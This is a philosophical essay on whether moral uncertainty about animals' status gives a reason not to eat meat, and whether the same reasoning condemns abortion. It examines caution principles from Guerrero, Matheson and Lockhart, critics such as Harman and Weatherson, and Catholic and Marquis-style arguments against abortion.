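# Moral uncertainty arguments against eating animals and their parallel with abortion

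## The argument from doubt and the question it raises

Many people who eat meat are unsure whether killing animals for food is wrong, and some philosophers argue that this uncertainty is already a reason to stop. If animals matter morally as much as some ethicists think, killing them is a grave wrong, whereas not eating them is wrong on almost no view. The argument requires only a serious chance that animals matter that much. Critics reply that the moral status of a human fetus is also disputed, so the same reasoning would count against abortion, a conclusion that many people drawn to the argument about meat do not accept.

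Seventeenth-century theologians argued over how to act when unsure what is right, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. Jansenists held that one should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. When philosophers returned to the problem in the late twentieth century, abortion was one of their main examples.

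In *The Case for a Morality of Radical Caution*, the writer Robert Jensen (2012) describes a conversation that raised both questions. Jensen gave up meat at 26, after a lobster at a restaurant in Washington, and worked out his reasons later. Animals feel pain, and most people recoil from gratuitous cruelty to them. Yet hardly anyone believes that a rat, a pig, a dog and a child count equally, and Jensen asks doubters to imagine all four in the path of a truck, with time to save only one. He finds no certain answer about the moral status of animals and doubts that anyone could have one. But he takes it as known that most people can live, and eat well, without meat, so he concludes that the cautious course is to stop eating animals until the moral question has a better answer.

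Jensen also supports abortion rights, and when he explained his vegetarianism to a friend, the friend asked, "couldn't the same approach argue for a ban on abortions?" Jensen partly accepts the comparison because he thinks the status of a fetus is as unclear as that of an animal. But he replies that the contexts differ. Most people can live well without meat, while women living under patriarchy often do not control the conditions of sex or their own fertility, so they need access to abortion to be free. He concludes that, out of concern for human flourishing, the cautious position is to leave the choice to women. He adds that the balance could change in a society with true gender justice.

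Jensen's reply doesn't make it any less likely that a fetus matters. It rests entirely on the burden of caution, which he considers near zero for meat and very high for abortion. He also considers this burden in his own diet. He still eats dairy, partly because serious food allergies would make it hard for him to stay healthy as a vegan. His reply gives little reason to change their minds to readers who think the burden is lower for abortion than he does, or who think no burden could excuse what might be a grave killing.

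### The pattern and its missing step

The argument is that if an act might be gravely wrong and abstaining is not wrong, one should abstain. *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (2012), a blog post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre, applies this reasoning to animals in almost the same terms. It argues that a person may think killing animals for food is probably permissible, but should not be certain of it. It adds that if the killing is wrong, it is wrong on something like the scale of murder, and that killing them brings no moral gain of that size. The post's next case is abortion.

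The argument from doubt depends on the idea of moral status. A being has moral status if its interests or life count for its own sake, so that it can be wronged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* notes that Kant opposed cruelty to animals because it might make people crueller to one another. That is a reason to spare a dog, but it would not give the dog moral status, because the reason is for the sake of other people.

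Philosophers express doubt about moral status as a credence, a degree of belief between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Someone with a credence of 0.49 that members of a species have moral status thinks it slightly more likely that they do not. Even so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it seems reckless for that person to do the animals massive harm for a very slight human benefit. The person would run a moral risk, the chance that an act they think permissible is wrong. In *Abortion and Moral Risk*, Moller (2011) treats the seriousness of such a risk as depending on both how likely the wrong is and how bad it would be, so believing that an act is probably permissible may not settle whether to do it.

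Still, doubt about an act and a safe alternative to it do not by themselves establish a duty to avoid it. Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, illustrates this with an argument that lacks a premise. Martha is choosing between steak and tofu. Eating the steak might be wrong, and eating vegetables is definitely permissible. The next line reads only "Missing Premise", and the conclusion is that Martha should not eat the steak. The missing premise must be a caution principle, meaning any rule that turns doubt about whether an act is wrong into a reason, or a duty, not to do it.

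Several philosophers have offered a rule to fill the blank line in the argument. Matheson (2021), in *Applying Moral Caution in the Face of Disagreement*, proposes that people who have thought an act over should refrain from it if they know that refraining is not wrong and they ought either to believe that the act is seriously wrong or to suspend judgement about whether it is. Guerrero (2007), in *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, defends a narrower rule about killing an organism when one knows that one does not know its moral status. Weatherson himself thinks the line should be left blank.

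### Three kinds of doubt

The demolition example does the most to make caution look obvious. In Guerrero's version, Jack and Jill both want to know whether an abandoned house is empty. Jack is counting the town's residents, so he only needs to knock, look inside the door and shout. Jill is about to knock the house down, so she may have to look in every room, perhaps twice. She needs to check more carefully because a mistake would do more harm.

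Opponents of abortion also use this example. In *If You Don't Know Whether the Unborn Is a Human Being*, Shlemon (2023) recalls the demolition of Seattle's Kingdome stadium with dynamite in March 2000. He imagines a supervisor who asks whether anyone is still inside, hears "I don't know", and gives the order anyway. Shlemon thinks a congressman reasoned the same way when he wrote that he did not know whether a newly fertilized egg was a human being, and that the decision about abortion belonged to the woman.

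Jill and the supervisor do not know whether anyone is inside, but they have no doubt about how much a person there would matter.

An angler who wonders whether a hooked fish feels pain is in a different position, because the fish plainly exists and the uncertainty is about what it is like. Evidence bears on such questions even when it does not settle them. Guerrero describes a dogsitter who has read Descartes, believes that dogs are machines without feeling, and keeps rolling a heavy wheelbarrow over a sleeping dog's tail because the other route is slightly longer. He is wrong about a fact, and he could have corrected his mistake by reading the science magazines on his coffee table.

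Other doubts would remain even with a complete description of the being. The philosopher Don Marquis argued in 1989 that killing is normally wrong because it deprives the victim of a valuable future, and that killing a fetus takes away a future of comparable value. Moller calls this the Deprivation Argument. Two people could agree on every detail of fetal development and still disagree about whether having such a future is enough to make killing the fetus gravely wrong.

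Jill's doubt about the house and the angler's doubt about the fish are factual uncertainty, which is doubt about how the world is. Doubt about whether a valuable future is enough is moral uncertainty, which is doubt about what matters morally and can remain when all the facts are known. Moller uses John Newton to show how someone could have the facts straight and still be badly wrong about the morality. Newton, who wrote "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships and later became an abolitionist. He had seen the cruelties of the trade first-hand while making a living from it. On Moller's reading, Newton changed his mind because he came to see the significance of facts he already knew, not because he learned new ones.

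The blog post *Introducing 'Merely Normative' Risk* (2008) compares a factual doubt about fetuses with a moral doubt held at the same credence. In the first case, there is a 10 per cent chance that fetuses have the mental capacities of a mature person. The post treats this as a decisive reason against abortion in typical circumstances. In the second case, everyone knows that a fetus has only a minimal mental life, but there is a 10 per cent chance that killing a being with such a life is as bad as killing a mature person. Philosophers disagree about whether the moral doubt should count as much as the factual doubt, less, or not at all.

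The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most people accept that human infants have the highest moral status, but that there is no such consensus about human fetuses or even great apes. Animals and fetuses, however, raise moral and factual doubts in different proportions. Few people doubt that a pig can suffer, so the doubts about pigs are mostly moral ones about how much their pain counts and whether their lives count as well. With fish, there is also the factual question of whether they can suffer.

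Shlemon's factual question, whether an early fetus is a human being, does little to settle the dispute over abortion. He says that the evidence that it is one is overwhelming, and that defenders of abortion rights such as David Boonin and Peter Singer accept it. If they accept it and still defend abortion, they must disagree with him about something else. Moller makes the general point that no fact about what the fetus is could show by itself that killing it was wrong, because one would still need a moral principle to get from the fact to the verdict. Some of the doubt about fetuses is neither clearly factual nor clearly moral. Marquis's argument, for example, requires the fetus to be the same individual as the child who later enjoys the valuable future, and whether it is depends on which theory of personal identity is true.

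This makes the demolition a weaker analogy than it seems. Jill can settle her doubt by searching the house for an afternoon and then get on with her job, but no search can settle whether a pig or a fetus has moral status. If Jensen is right that no definitive answer is possible, his advice to abstain until we understand better means abstaining permanently. That may be the right policy, but the Kingdome example does not show that it is, because the caution it calls for is brief.

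### Wrong, blameworthy, illegal

Some writers who argue from doubt conclude that the act is wrong, others that the person who does it deserves blame, and others that the law should forbid it.

Someone can deserve blame for an act that turns out to be right, as in a well-known medical case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A physician has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very likely relieve the complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one is a perfect cure and the other will kill the patient, and she has no way to tell which is which. If she gambled on B and it happened to be the cure, she would have done what she ought to do judged by the facts alone, but we would still blame her. Guerrero describes the reverse case, in which a president does the wrong thing but is not to blame, because she consults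 every relevant expert and deliberates carefully before signing a law that does harm nobody could have foreseen.

Defenders of the argument from doubt disagree about which side of this line it falls on. Matheson imagines Vlad operating a car crusher when one friend screams that her daughter has climbed into the next car and another says he is quite sure she has not. In Matheson's view, it would be wrong for Vlad to crush the car before checking, even if it is empty, because wrongness here depends on what Vlad knows. Guerrero makes the weaker claim that someone who kills a pig while knowingly unsure of its status, and with no weighty moral reason to kill it, is blameworthy. For Guerrero, whether the killing was also objectively wrong depends on the pig's actual status.

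Blame also depends on what a person is aware of. On the initial account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, a person is blameworthy only if they are aware of what they are doing and of its moral significance. Someone who has never had doubts about eating meat might therefore avoid blame that applies to someone who has, even though the pig is affected in the same way.

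Whether abortion should be legal is a separate question from whether it is wrong. Howdle (2022) points out in *What If a Fetus Were a Person?* that some people think abortion is morally wrong but want it to be legal because of the harm that illegal, unregulated abortion does. Shlemon's argument does not allow for this view. He holds that a lawmaker who does not know whether the unborn is a human being should work to make abortion illegal until someone finds out.

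The friend who questioned Jensen also moved from a personal choice to a legal ban. Jensen had stopped eating meat but had not proposed outlawing it. He does not preach on the subject, and he helps serve the meat dishes at potlucks. The matching question about abortion would have been whether a woman unsure of the fetus's status should herself decide against ending the pregnancy. Jensen answered the question about a ban by saying that women need the legal freedom to choose, which leaves open what a woman in doubt should choose.

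That unanswered question gives force to the symmetry charge, the objection that a caution principle strong enough to condemn eating animals also condemns abortion or destroying embryos. Weatherson remarks that the two arguments seldom appear together, especially in America, where vegetarians and opponents of abortion have mostly ended up in opposite political camps. Anyone who finds the argument about meat plausible has to decide what to do about the argument against abortion. One can accept both conclusions, as Matheson's rule in its full strength requires. One can reject both arguments, as Weatherson does, because he thinks moral doubt should not guide action. Or one can accept the conclusion about meat and reject the one about abortion, but then one must identify a relevant difference, either between the animal and the fetus or between giving up a food and carrying a pregnancy to term.

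## Guerrero's principle "Don't Know, Don't Kill"

Anyone who wants to accept the argument about meat but not the one about abortion needs a caution principle that can treat the two cases differently. Guerrero's is a natural candidate because it makes an exception when something morally weighty compels the killing. He arrived at it through a dispute about blame, in which eating animals was at first only an example.

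The dispute is about when ignorance excuses wrongdoing. In *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate*, Harman (2011) describes Anne, who spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee, believing it is sugar. Most people would blame her for the poisoning only if the mistake were her own fault. The philosopher Gideon Rosen extends this to moral mistakes, arguing that someone who acts wrongly because they do not know a moral truth is to blame only if they are to blame for not knowing it. His main example is a Hittite lord of the second millennium BC who buys and sells people and breaks up their families. Rosen does not blame the lord, because he thinks only a moral genius could have recognized at that time that slavery was wrong.

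Guerrero suspects that the lord is to blame for his ignorance. He thinks the lord, like Jill with the abandoned house, had to check more carefully because so much was at stake, and that someone who beats captives has every reason to ask whether it is wrong. But this does not refute Rosen, who already allows blame for ignorance that is a person's own fault. To refute him, Guerrero needs an example of someone who has thought as hard as anyone could expect, still acts wrongly out of ignorance, and is to blame anyway.

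### Douglas and the pig

Douglas is thinking of killing a healthy pig for dinner. He wonders whether the pig has significant moral status, meaning status that would make killing it for food wrong. If he knew that it did, he would let it live. He thinks hard but cannot answer the question. He has plenty of other food that he would find enjoyable and nourishing, and that he knows is permissible to eat. Still undecided, he kills and eats the pig because he likes the taste.

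Guerrero stipulates that pigs do have this status, because Rosen's thesis is about people who are ignorant of a moral truth, and Douglas would not be ignorant of one if pigs did not matter. Douglas acts from ignorance, since he would have spared the pig had he known. His ignorance is not his fault, because he made a reasonable effort to answer a question that Guerrero considers much harder than the question of slavery. Yet Guerrero finds it natural to blame him, because Douglas knew that killing the pig would be wrong if it had this status, knew that he could not tell whether it did, and had no pressing reason to kill it.

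Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, rejects such caution principles but agrees that mere moral ignorance is no excuse. She argues that a wrongdoer who knew his other option was permissible cannot defend himself by saying he was only 30 per cent confident that the act was wrong. But she explains the blame by a lack of concern: people are to blame for a wrong when they care too little about the features of the act that in fact make it wrong. If pigs matter, Douglas is to blame because he knew he was killing a pig and did it anyway. If they do not, he did nothing wrong, and Harman has no ground for blaming him. Guerrero's case assumes that pigs do matter, so it cannot show that the doubt itself makes Douglas blameworthy.

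Philosophers still disagree about whether moral ignorance ever excuses wrongdoing. Biebel lists Guerrero among those who think it never does, but Guerrero's claim is weaker. He excuses a president who signed a harmful law after consulting every expert she could, and he considers her morally ignorant.

### What the principle covers

Douglas violates a principle that Guerrero calls "Don't Know, Don't Kill." Under this principle, if someone knows that she does not know whether a living organism has significant moral status, she is blameworthy for killing it or having it killed, unless she believes that something of substantial moral significance compels her to.

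The principle applies only to someone who knows that she does not know whether what she is killing matters morally. A person may fail to know that pigs matter because she has never thought about it, because she has wrongly concluded that they do not, or because she has thought about it and cannot decide. Only the undecided person knowingly takes a chance, so the principle covers only her. Rosen could therefore retreat to the claim that blameless ignorance excuses people who are unaware of their ignorance, and Guerrero allows that this narrower claim may be true. He expects it to excuse few people, though, because failing to ask is usually a fault. Someone who demolishes a house without wondering whether anyone is inside is not excused because the question never occurred to her. Guerrero contrasts her with Clint, who has two switches for his kitchen light. One of them gives two people in New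 York heart attacks, through a connection nobody could guess, so Clint has no reason to ask about it. People who eat pork without thinking about it are closer to the demolisher than to Clint, since everyone knows that a pig had to die for it.

The principle applies only when a person doubts whether a being has significant moral status. She may be sure that a pig's pain counts for something, yet the principle still applies if she is unsure whether killing the pig painlessly would wrong it. Her doubt may come from missing facts or from uncertainty about what matters morally. Guerrero considers defining this doubt numerically, for example as a credence between 0.35 and 0.65, but he sees no basis for such precision and prefers to speak of not knowing.

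Don't Know, Don't Kill covers killing an organism or having it killed. Guerrero sketches a separate principle, Don't Know, Don't Injure, for causing pain. A shopper who buys a pork chop did not kill the pig, which was already dead when she entered the shop, so the claim that she had it killed needs an argument, and Guerrero does not give one. But he treats a person who uses paper and wooden desks as having trees killed, and he thinks that many instances of eating animals violate Don't Know, Don't Kill, so he evidently means to include ordinary customers.

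The exception applies if the person believes that something morally substantial compels her to kill the organism and has taken reasonable care in reaching that belief. The belief need not be true, because otherwise she would be to blame for an honest mistake about what is important. Without the requirement of reasonable care, she could kill an organism to save one of her twenty cars if she thought the car important enough. Guerrero thinks that losing one of twenty cars, stubbing a toe and walking ten miles in the sun may all have some moral significance, but not a substantial amount.

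One could define "compels" mathematically. Suppose Douglas has a credence of 0.5 that pigs have significant moral status, and that killing a pig does 100 points of harm if they have it and none if they do not. The expected harm is 0.5 × 100 = 50 points, so killing the pig is better than abstaining only if it brings more than 50 points of benefit. In general, a benefit of *b* points outweighs the expected harm only when the credence is below *b*/100, the break-even credence. If the taste of pork were worth one point, the break-even credence would be 1 per cent.

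Guerrero finds this reading interesting but seldom usable, because people rarely have such numbers. He prefers the everyday sense, in which someone feels compelled when she believes she has decisive moral reason to act, all things considered. A person who must kill either a human infant or an organism of unknown status has decisive reason to kill the organism. Douglas has no such reason and does not think he does. The exception is also why Guerrero believes only a minority of abortions violate the principle.

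### Blame when nothing was in danger

The principle is about blame, and Guerrero holds that Douglas would be blameworthy even if pigs turned out not to matter. He distinguishes two kinds of risky act. The first puts something with moral status in real danger, as reckless driving on a busy street does. The second might endanger such a thing for all the person knows, as demolishing a building without looking inside does. If the building was empty, nobody was ever in danger, but most people would still blame the demolisher. Douglas's act is of the first kind if pigs matter and the second if they do not. He cannot tell which kind it is when he picks up the knife, so a rule that is to guide him then has to cover both.

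Guerrero admits that fewer people agree that someone is blameworthy when there was no real danger. His clearest examples involve someone who doesn't know a fact, such as whether anyone is in the building. Harman and Weatherson disagree with him about whether these examples carry over to purely moral doubt.

Guerrero looks for support in general moral theories. An act-utilitarian, who judges acts by their effect on total welfare, might adopt the principle as a working rule because it errs on the side of caution. A virtue ethicist might think that a good person does not take needless chances with what may matter. In T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject, and Guerrero finds it hard to see who could reasonably reject this one. A meat eater might object that it protects only beings who could never be party to the agreement. Guerrero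 replies that it would also protect people in comas, and any of us might end up in one. He also imagines representatives choosing moral rules from behind John Rawls's veil of ignorance, without knowing whose lives they represent. He suggests giving a representative to every sentient creature, meaning any that can have good or bad experiences.

This support is tentative. Guerrero says the utilitarian case depends on facts he does not try to establish. Giving pigs a representative behind the veil also assumes that their interests count, which is close to what Douglas was unsure about.

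Guerrero's most vivid argument imagines visitors from space who are rational and sentient but cannot interact richly with us. Perhaps we seem to them as pigs seem to us. They know that they are unsure whether we have significant moral status. We would want them to follow the principle, and Guerrero thinks they ought to, so he asks whether we shouldn't follow it too. The story makes it uncomfortable to treat our doubt about pigs as permission to kill them. But we know that human beings matter, so we know the visitors would be endangering something with moral status, and it is hard to keep that knowledge from affecting our judgment. Fewer people would blame the visitors for killing grass, even if they were equally unsure about its moral status.

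### Trees, bricks and cars

Guerrero tests the principle on people whose doubts seem too slight or too strange to matter. One woman has a credence of 0.95 that trees lack significant moral status. She knows she isn't certain, so the principle, taken literally, implies that she is blameworthy whenever she has a tree killed for a table she doesn't need. Another person is unsure about the moral status of everything, including bacteria, bricks and trucks.

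His remedy for the woman is a variant, Pretty Uncertain, Don't Kill, which applies only to someone whose confidence is below about 0.8. This allows her to buy her table, but a fixed threshold excuses too many other people. Someone who is 85 per cent sure that pigs lack the status would also be excused, although taking a 15 per cent chance of committing a grave wrong for the sake of a flavour is the kind of risk the argument from doubt was about. Harman's case of Barbara, a police officer with bad aim, shows the problem more clearly. Barbara has promised to practise at a shooting range and is 90 per cent sure that it is empty, but a cleaner may be moving around behind the targets. She obviously should not shoot, yet her confidence is well above 0.8. A defensible threshold would have to rise with the gravity of the possible wrong, and that would bring back the calculation that Guerrero set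 aside as impractical.

Guerrero largely accepts that a person who doubts everything is blameworthy for using paper, but he points out that this does not imply that using paper is objectively wrong. If she really thinks that trees may matter and a plastic bag is within reach, then by taking the paper one she ignores what she believes may be a moral reason. We likewise blame a driver who speeds through a stop light without knowing whether the way is clear, even when we know that the junction is deserted. This is a good reply when the doubt is sincere and the alternative is easy. Many of her other doubts fall under the principle's exception, since people usually kill bacteria to protect someone's health.

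The reply is weaker for a person who has doubts about the moral status of bacteria and also thinks that her own health has no moral importance. Read literally, the principle makes her blameworthy for taking an antibiotic she needs. Guerrero says that such a person is hardly intelligible, and that moral principles may not apply to her in the regular way. This sets the case aside without showing that the principle handles it. The problem arises because the principle applies to any doubt a person has, however poor her grounds for it.

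Another worry is that the reasoning behind Don't Know, Don't Kill may also support a similar principle, Don't Know, Don't Drive, which would make the reasoning suspect if that principle is absurd. Don't Know, Don't Drive makes driving blameworthy for anyone who knows that she does not know whether it will injure someone or lead to catastrophe for future people, unless something morally substantial compels her to drive. Guerrero answers that this principle is not absurd. He argues that drivers are nearly certain that a given trip will hurt nobody, and that many of them have no real alternative to the car. He imagines a driver who is truly unsure and could travel another way explaining to a victim that she knew the danger but "I really hate the bus".

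The point about alternatives is sound, because someone who would otherwise have to walk for miles in her daily life has a substantial reason to drive. The point about near-certainty again depends on a threshold, and 0.8 is far too low. Guerrero is right that someone whose confidence of hitting nobody is 0.8 or less really should not be driving, but the same is true of someone whose confidence is 0.9. Few well-informed drivers could claim to be nearly certain that driving does not damage the climate. Guerrero accepts the implication that if driving may be helping to make the planet uninhabitable, people should drive no more than they think morally necessary.

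### Lockhart's rule and Matheson's principle

In a 2000 book, the philosopher Ted Lockhart defended the more general rule of choosing whichever act is most probably morally right. In his review *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences, by Ted Lockhart*, Weatherson applies the rule to a choice between steak and tofu, where it favors the tofu if there is even slight moral doubt about eating the steak. Weatherson notes that Lockhart does not discuss vegetarianism, though Lockhart endorses what the rule implies about abortion.

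Lockhart's rule is very demanding because it needs no threshold. Matheson gives the example of one act that is 89 per cent likely to be permissible and another that is 93 per cent likely. Under the rule, choosing the first would be a mistake, however minor the possible wrong and however much the person would lose by giving up that act. Lockhart amends the rule to allow for seriousness. Where rightness comes in degrees, he thinks people should maximise the expected degree of rightness, and where they cannot work that out, they should choose the act that most probably does so. The amendment deals with minor wrongs, but it requires estimates of probability and moral value that Guerrero thinks people seldom have.

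*Moral Caution and the Epistemology of Disagreement* (Matheson 2016) starts from what a person ought to believe rather than what she actually believes. Its rule, Moral Caution, applies when she ought at least to suspend judgement about whether an act is seriously wrong and knows that refraining is not. The story of Vlad and the car crusher motivates the rule. Matheson's later paper adds a second man, Uri, who has his own remote control and may crush the car, though Vlad may not, because Uri knows that it is empty.

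Matheson uses an argument about disagreement to get from cars to meat. Eleven colleagues, all good at arithmetic, are splitting a restaurant bill, and each works out the shares alone. Five make it 33 dollars each, four make it 27 and two make it 31. Matheson thinks all of them, including any who got it right, should suspend judgement until they check. He sees intelligent, informed and open-minded people as divided in much the same way over whether it is a serious wrong to eat animals when survival does not depend on it, except that they have no comparable way to check the answer. He concludes that anyone who knows about this division should suspend judgement too.

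Abstaining from meat is not similarly controversial. A few philosophers have argued against vegetarianism, but Matheson compares them to one colleague who calculates each share of a bill as 39 dollars when nine others calculate 37. The best explanation is that the one colleague made a mistake. People can therefore know that not eating meat is permissible, and the principle implies that eating it is wrong in most circumstances. The principle does not apply where abstaining is also controversial. Matheson's example is cancer research on animals, which some people think it would be seriously wrong to give up.

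Matheson has a better answer than Guerrero to the person who doubts everything. He treats an act as permissible unless there is some positive reason to think it wrong, and nobody has such a reason in the case of bricks. But his principle makes a person's duties depend on what the experts of her time think. If they were evenly divided over whether interracial marriage is a serious wrong, his principle would forbid anyone who knew of the division from marrying someone of another race, because staying single is plainly permissible.

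Matheson offers two responses. The first is to accept the result as a misfortune, because a bad intellectual climate can make otherwise permissible choices impermissible. The second is to weaken the principle so that it applies only when refraining requires no significant moral sacrifice from the person. The first is hard to believe, since the couple would wrong nobody by marrying and would lose a great deal by refraining. The weaker principle permits the marriage and still rules out most meals with meat, though Matheson concedes that it would apply less widely to abortion. It also brings his view close to Guerrero's, which already had an exception for weighty reasons.

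### One dinner under three rules

All three philosophers have grounds to criticise Douglas in the original story, because he cannot decide about the pig, knows that his other food is permissible, and wants pork only for the taste. Lockhart would call the choice irrational, since he presents his rule as a norm of rational action. Guerrero calls Douglas blameworthy, and Matheson's principle implies that the killing is wrong.

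Suppose that Douglas is 95 per cent sure that pigs lack significant moral status, and that his evidence justifies this confidence. Under Lockhart's original rule he should still eat something else, because the other food is certainly permissible and the pig is only very probably so. Matheson's principle no longer applies, because Douglas's evidence is good enough that he need not suspend judgement. Guerrero's principle as first stated still applies, because Douglas knows that he does not know whether pigs have significant moral status, but the variant with the 0.8 threshold does not apply.

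The results change again if Douglas has read the arguments on both sides, dismissed the case for animals and become certain that pigs do not matter. For Lockhart, the pig and the other food are then equally safe choices. Guerrero's principle does not apply, because Douglas is unaware of any ignorance, although Guerrero might still fault him for how he became so sure. Only Matheson's principle counts against the meal, because Douglas knows that well-informed people disagree and so ought to suspend judgement, whether or not he does. Many people who eat meat with a clear conscience are in roughly this position, and Matheson's principle applies to them because it does not depend on their feeling doubt.

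Finally, suppose that Douglas is undecided about the pig but has promised pork to a guest, and thinks that breaking the promise might be wrong too. He no longer knows that sparing the pig is permissible, so Matheson's principle does not apply. Under Lockhart's original rule, he should choose the option that is more likely to be permissible. If he thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that killing the pig is permissible and a 70 per cent chance that breaking the promise is, he should break the promise. If the figures were reversed, he should kill the pig. Guerrero's principle still applies, and Douglas's blameworthiness depends on whether he could reasonably believe that a promise about dinner compels him to kill. It is hard to see how he could, so he would be blameworthy for killing the pig even though he knows of no option that is morally safe.

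## The same reasoning applied to abortion

Douglas could have eaten something else for dinner. A woman with an unwanted pregnancy also has an alternative, because she can usually carry the pregnancy to term, and hardly anyone thinks it would be wrong of her to do so. If she is unsure whether the fetus matters as much as a child does, her position looks a lot like his. The symmetry charge turns this likeness into an argument:

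1. If a person seriously doubts whether an act is a grave wrong, and knows that refraining is not wrong, the person ought to refrain.
2. There is serious doubt about whether the animals people eat have a moral status that makes killing them for food a grave wrong.
3. There is serious doubt about whether a human fetus has a moral status that makes abortion a grave wrong.
4. Morality almost never requires anyone to eat meat, and it seldom requires a woman to have an abortion.
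5. So the two conclusions stand or fall together. A caution principle that condemns eating meat also condemns most abortions, and one too weak to condemn abortion is too weak to condemn eating meat.

Anyone who wants to keep the conclusion about meat but not the one about abortion has to find a fault in this argument. Some say that pregnancy is a far greater burden than a change of diet, and they reject the caution principle in step 1 as it stands because it ignores the burden of refraining. Others reject every such principle because they think moral doubt should not guide action at all. Others point out that pigs have experiences and early fetuses probably do not, so they deny that the doubt in step 3 is as serious as the doubt in step 2. And some reject step 4 because they think that giving up meat or continuing a pregnancy might itself be wrong. The objection about burden does not apply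 to embryos outside the body, since nobody has to carry them, and *Moral uncertainty in bioethical argumentation* uses the argument from doubt to defend opposition to research on such embryos.

### The older argument

This reasoning was used against abortion before it was used against eating animals. Moller traces the idea that moral risk alone can rule out an act to Catholic tradition. He cites the *Declaration on Procured Abortion* (1974), in which the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, the Vatican office responsible for doctrine, wrote that even if it were doubtful whether a fetus is already a person, "it is objectively a grave sin to dare to risk murder."

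The doubt was about when a fetus receives a spiritual soul. In the Middle Ages, most theologians thought this happened only after the first few weeks, and some respected authors were more lenient about abortions before that point. In the seventeenth century, Pope Innocent XI condemned writers who used this delay to excuse early abortion. The Congregation insists that the Church still considered abortion gravely wrong at every stage, but that doesn't mean the Church always considered it homicide. According to the encyclopedia article *Abortion*, for several centuries the Church treated early abortion more as a sexual sin than as killing.

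The argument from doubt allows the Church to treat an early abortion as a possible homicide without deciding when the soul arrives. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith explicitly leaves that question open in a note. It argues that the soul's probable presence is enough, and that nobody can ever prove its absence. John Paul II repeated the point in *Evangelium Vitae* (1995), a papal letter on the value of human life, writing that "the mere probability that a human person is involved would suffice" to justify an absolute prohibition on killing embryos.

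Besides arguing from doubt, both texts hold that a new human life begins at fertilization, and the Congregation adds that this life would deserve protection even if the soul came later. Neither text gives any weight to the hardship that refusing an abortion can cause. The Congregation acknowledges that refusal can endanger a woman's health or even her life, and that another child can be a burden, especially if there is reason to fear a disability, but it denies that any of this could justify the killing.

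The Congregation had no similar doubt about animals, because it held that everything in the visible universe exists for the sake of man. A Catholic who agrees can therefore accept the argument about abortion and reject step 2 of the symmetry charge. Opponents of abortion who appeal to doubt without relying on this theology need some other reason to be sure that killing pigs for food is permissible.

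Lockhart came to a similar verdict on secular grounds. He held that we should choose whichever act is most likely to be right, and concluded that in the vast majority of cases "not having an abortion is the reasonable choice of action," because a woman risks no serious wrong by continuing her pregnancy. *If abortion substantially risks homicide, it should be illegal* cites the same observation in arguing for a ban after ten weeks. William MacAskill quotes Lockhart's conclusion in a 2019 article that shares its title with the Uehiro Centre post.

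Moller objects that Lockhart reaches his verdict by assuming that only moral norms matter. A woman who thinks abortion is probably permissible may have strong self-interested reasons to have one. She can grant that morality gives her a slight reason to refrain and still conclude that she has more reason overall to go ahead. MacAskill makes a parallel point about meat. If someone sees no moral reason against eating it and would enjoy it, then on that view eating it is the better choice. So an argument from moral risk, whether about meat or abortion, has to show that the risk is large enough to outweigh what the person would give up, not just that one option is morally safe.

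### How easy it is to be wrong

Moller directs his own argument at people who have studied the arguments against abortion, found a flaw in each, and concluded that abortion is permissible. He asks whether they can stop deliberating at that point, and uses the Deprivation Argument to show why they perhaps should not.

Marquis (1989), in *Why Abortion is Immoral*, asks why it is wrong to kill adults like ourselves. His answer is that the victim loses all the experiences, activities, projects and enjoyments that would have made up the rest of their life. He rejects the explanation that friends would grieve, since it is also wrong to kill a hermit. He argues that a typical fetus has a future like ours, so killing it is normally about as wrong as killing an adult. He sets aside some hard cases, such as pregnancies that result from rape or endanger the woman's life.

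Marquis supports his argument about abortion by comparing it with one about cruelty to animals. Inflicting pain on people is wrong because suffering is a misfortune, and animals suffer too, so wanton cruelty to them is wrong even though they are not persons. Marquis thinks the two arguments have the same structure, since a fetus need not be a person to lose a valuable future. He also allows that some mammals may have futures enough like ours to make killing them seriously wrong, though he does not try to settle which. Someone who thinks Marquis might be right therefore has a reason to worry about abortion and a less definite reason to worry about killing pigs.

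One can resist the argument by denying that the fetus and the later child are the same individual. On psychological theories of personal identity, a person continues to exist through overlapping chains of memories, intentions and other mental states. No such chain connects an early fetus to a child, so on these theories abortion does not deprive the early fetus of a childhood. Moller notes that nearly 90 per cent of abortions take place in the first trimester, when this objection is strongest. But animalists hold that each of us is a human organism, which existed before it could think. If they are right, the fetus probably is the same individual as the child, except perhaps in the first two weeks or so, when it can still divide into twins.

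Another way is to grant that the fetus loses a valuable future but deny that the woman owes it the use of her body, as Judith Jarvis Thomson did with her example of a kidnapped person forced to keep a violinist alive. Moller answers with an example in which someone who has put their life savings into a Persian carpet meets a stranger with a bleeding artery in a remote place. Only the carpet can stanch the wound, and people overwhelmingly think the owner must give it up. Moller draws on research suggesting that we feel obliged to help when we see ourselves and the victim as members of one group in an emergency, and feel free to refuse when someone forces us into a stranger's separate troubles. To be sure that the woman owes the fetus nothing, one would have to know which situation pregnancy resembles and whether this way of grouping people matters morally.

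The Deprivation Argument has other critics. *Killing, Abortion, and Contraception* (1990) takes up the objection that contraception would also deprive something of a future. It proposes the sperm and ovum together as the most promising candidate for the victim, but Marquis had already considered and rejected that candidate.

Moller thinks nobody should be very confident about questions this obscure, since we have often changed our minds about them and think many intelligent people get them wrong. He compares someone who rejects the Deprivation Argument outright to a husband who bets everything on one company's shares after a complicated analysis of currencies and consumer demand, dismissing any chance of a mistake. His wife doesn't have to find a mistake in the analysis to know that such analyses often contain one. Matheson reaches a similar conclusion from disagreement among experts, while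 Moller relies mainly on the difficulty of the questions.

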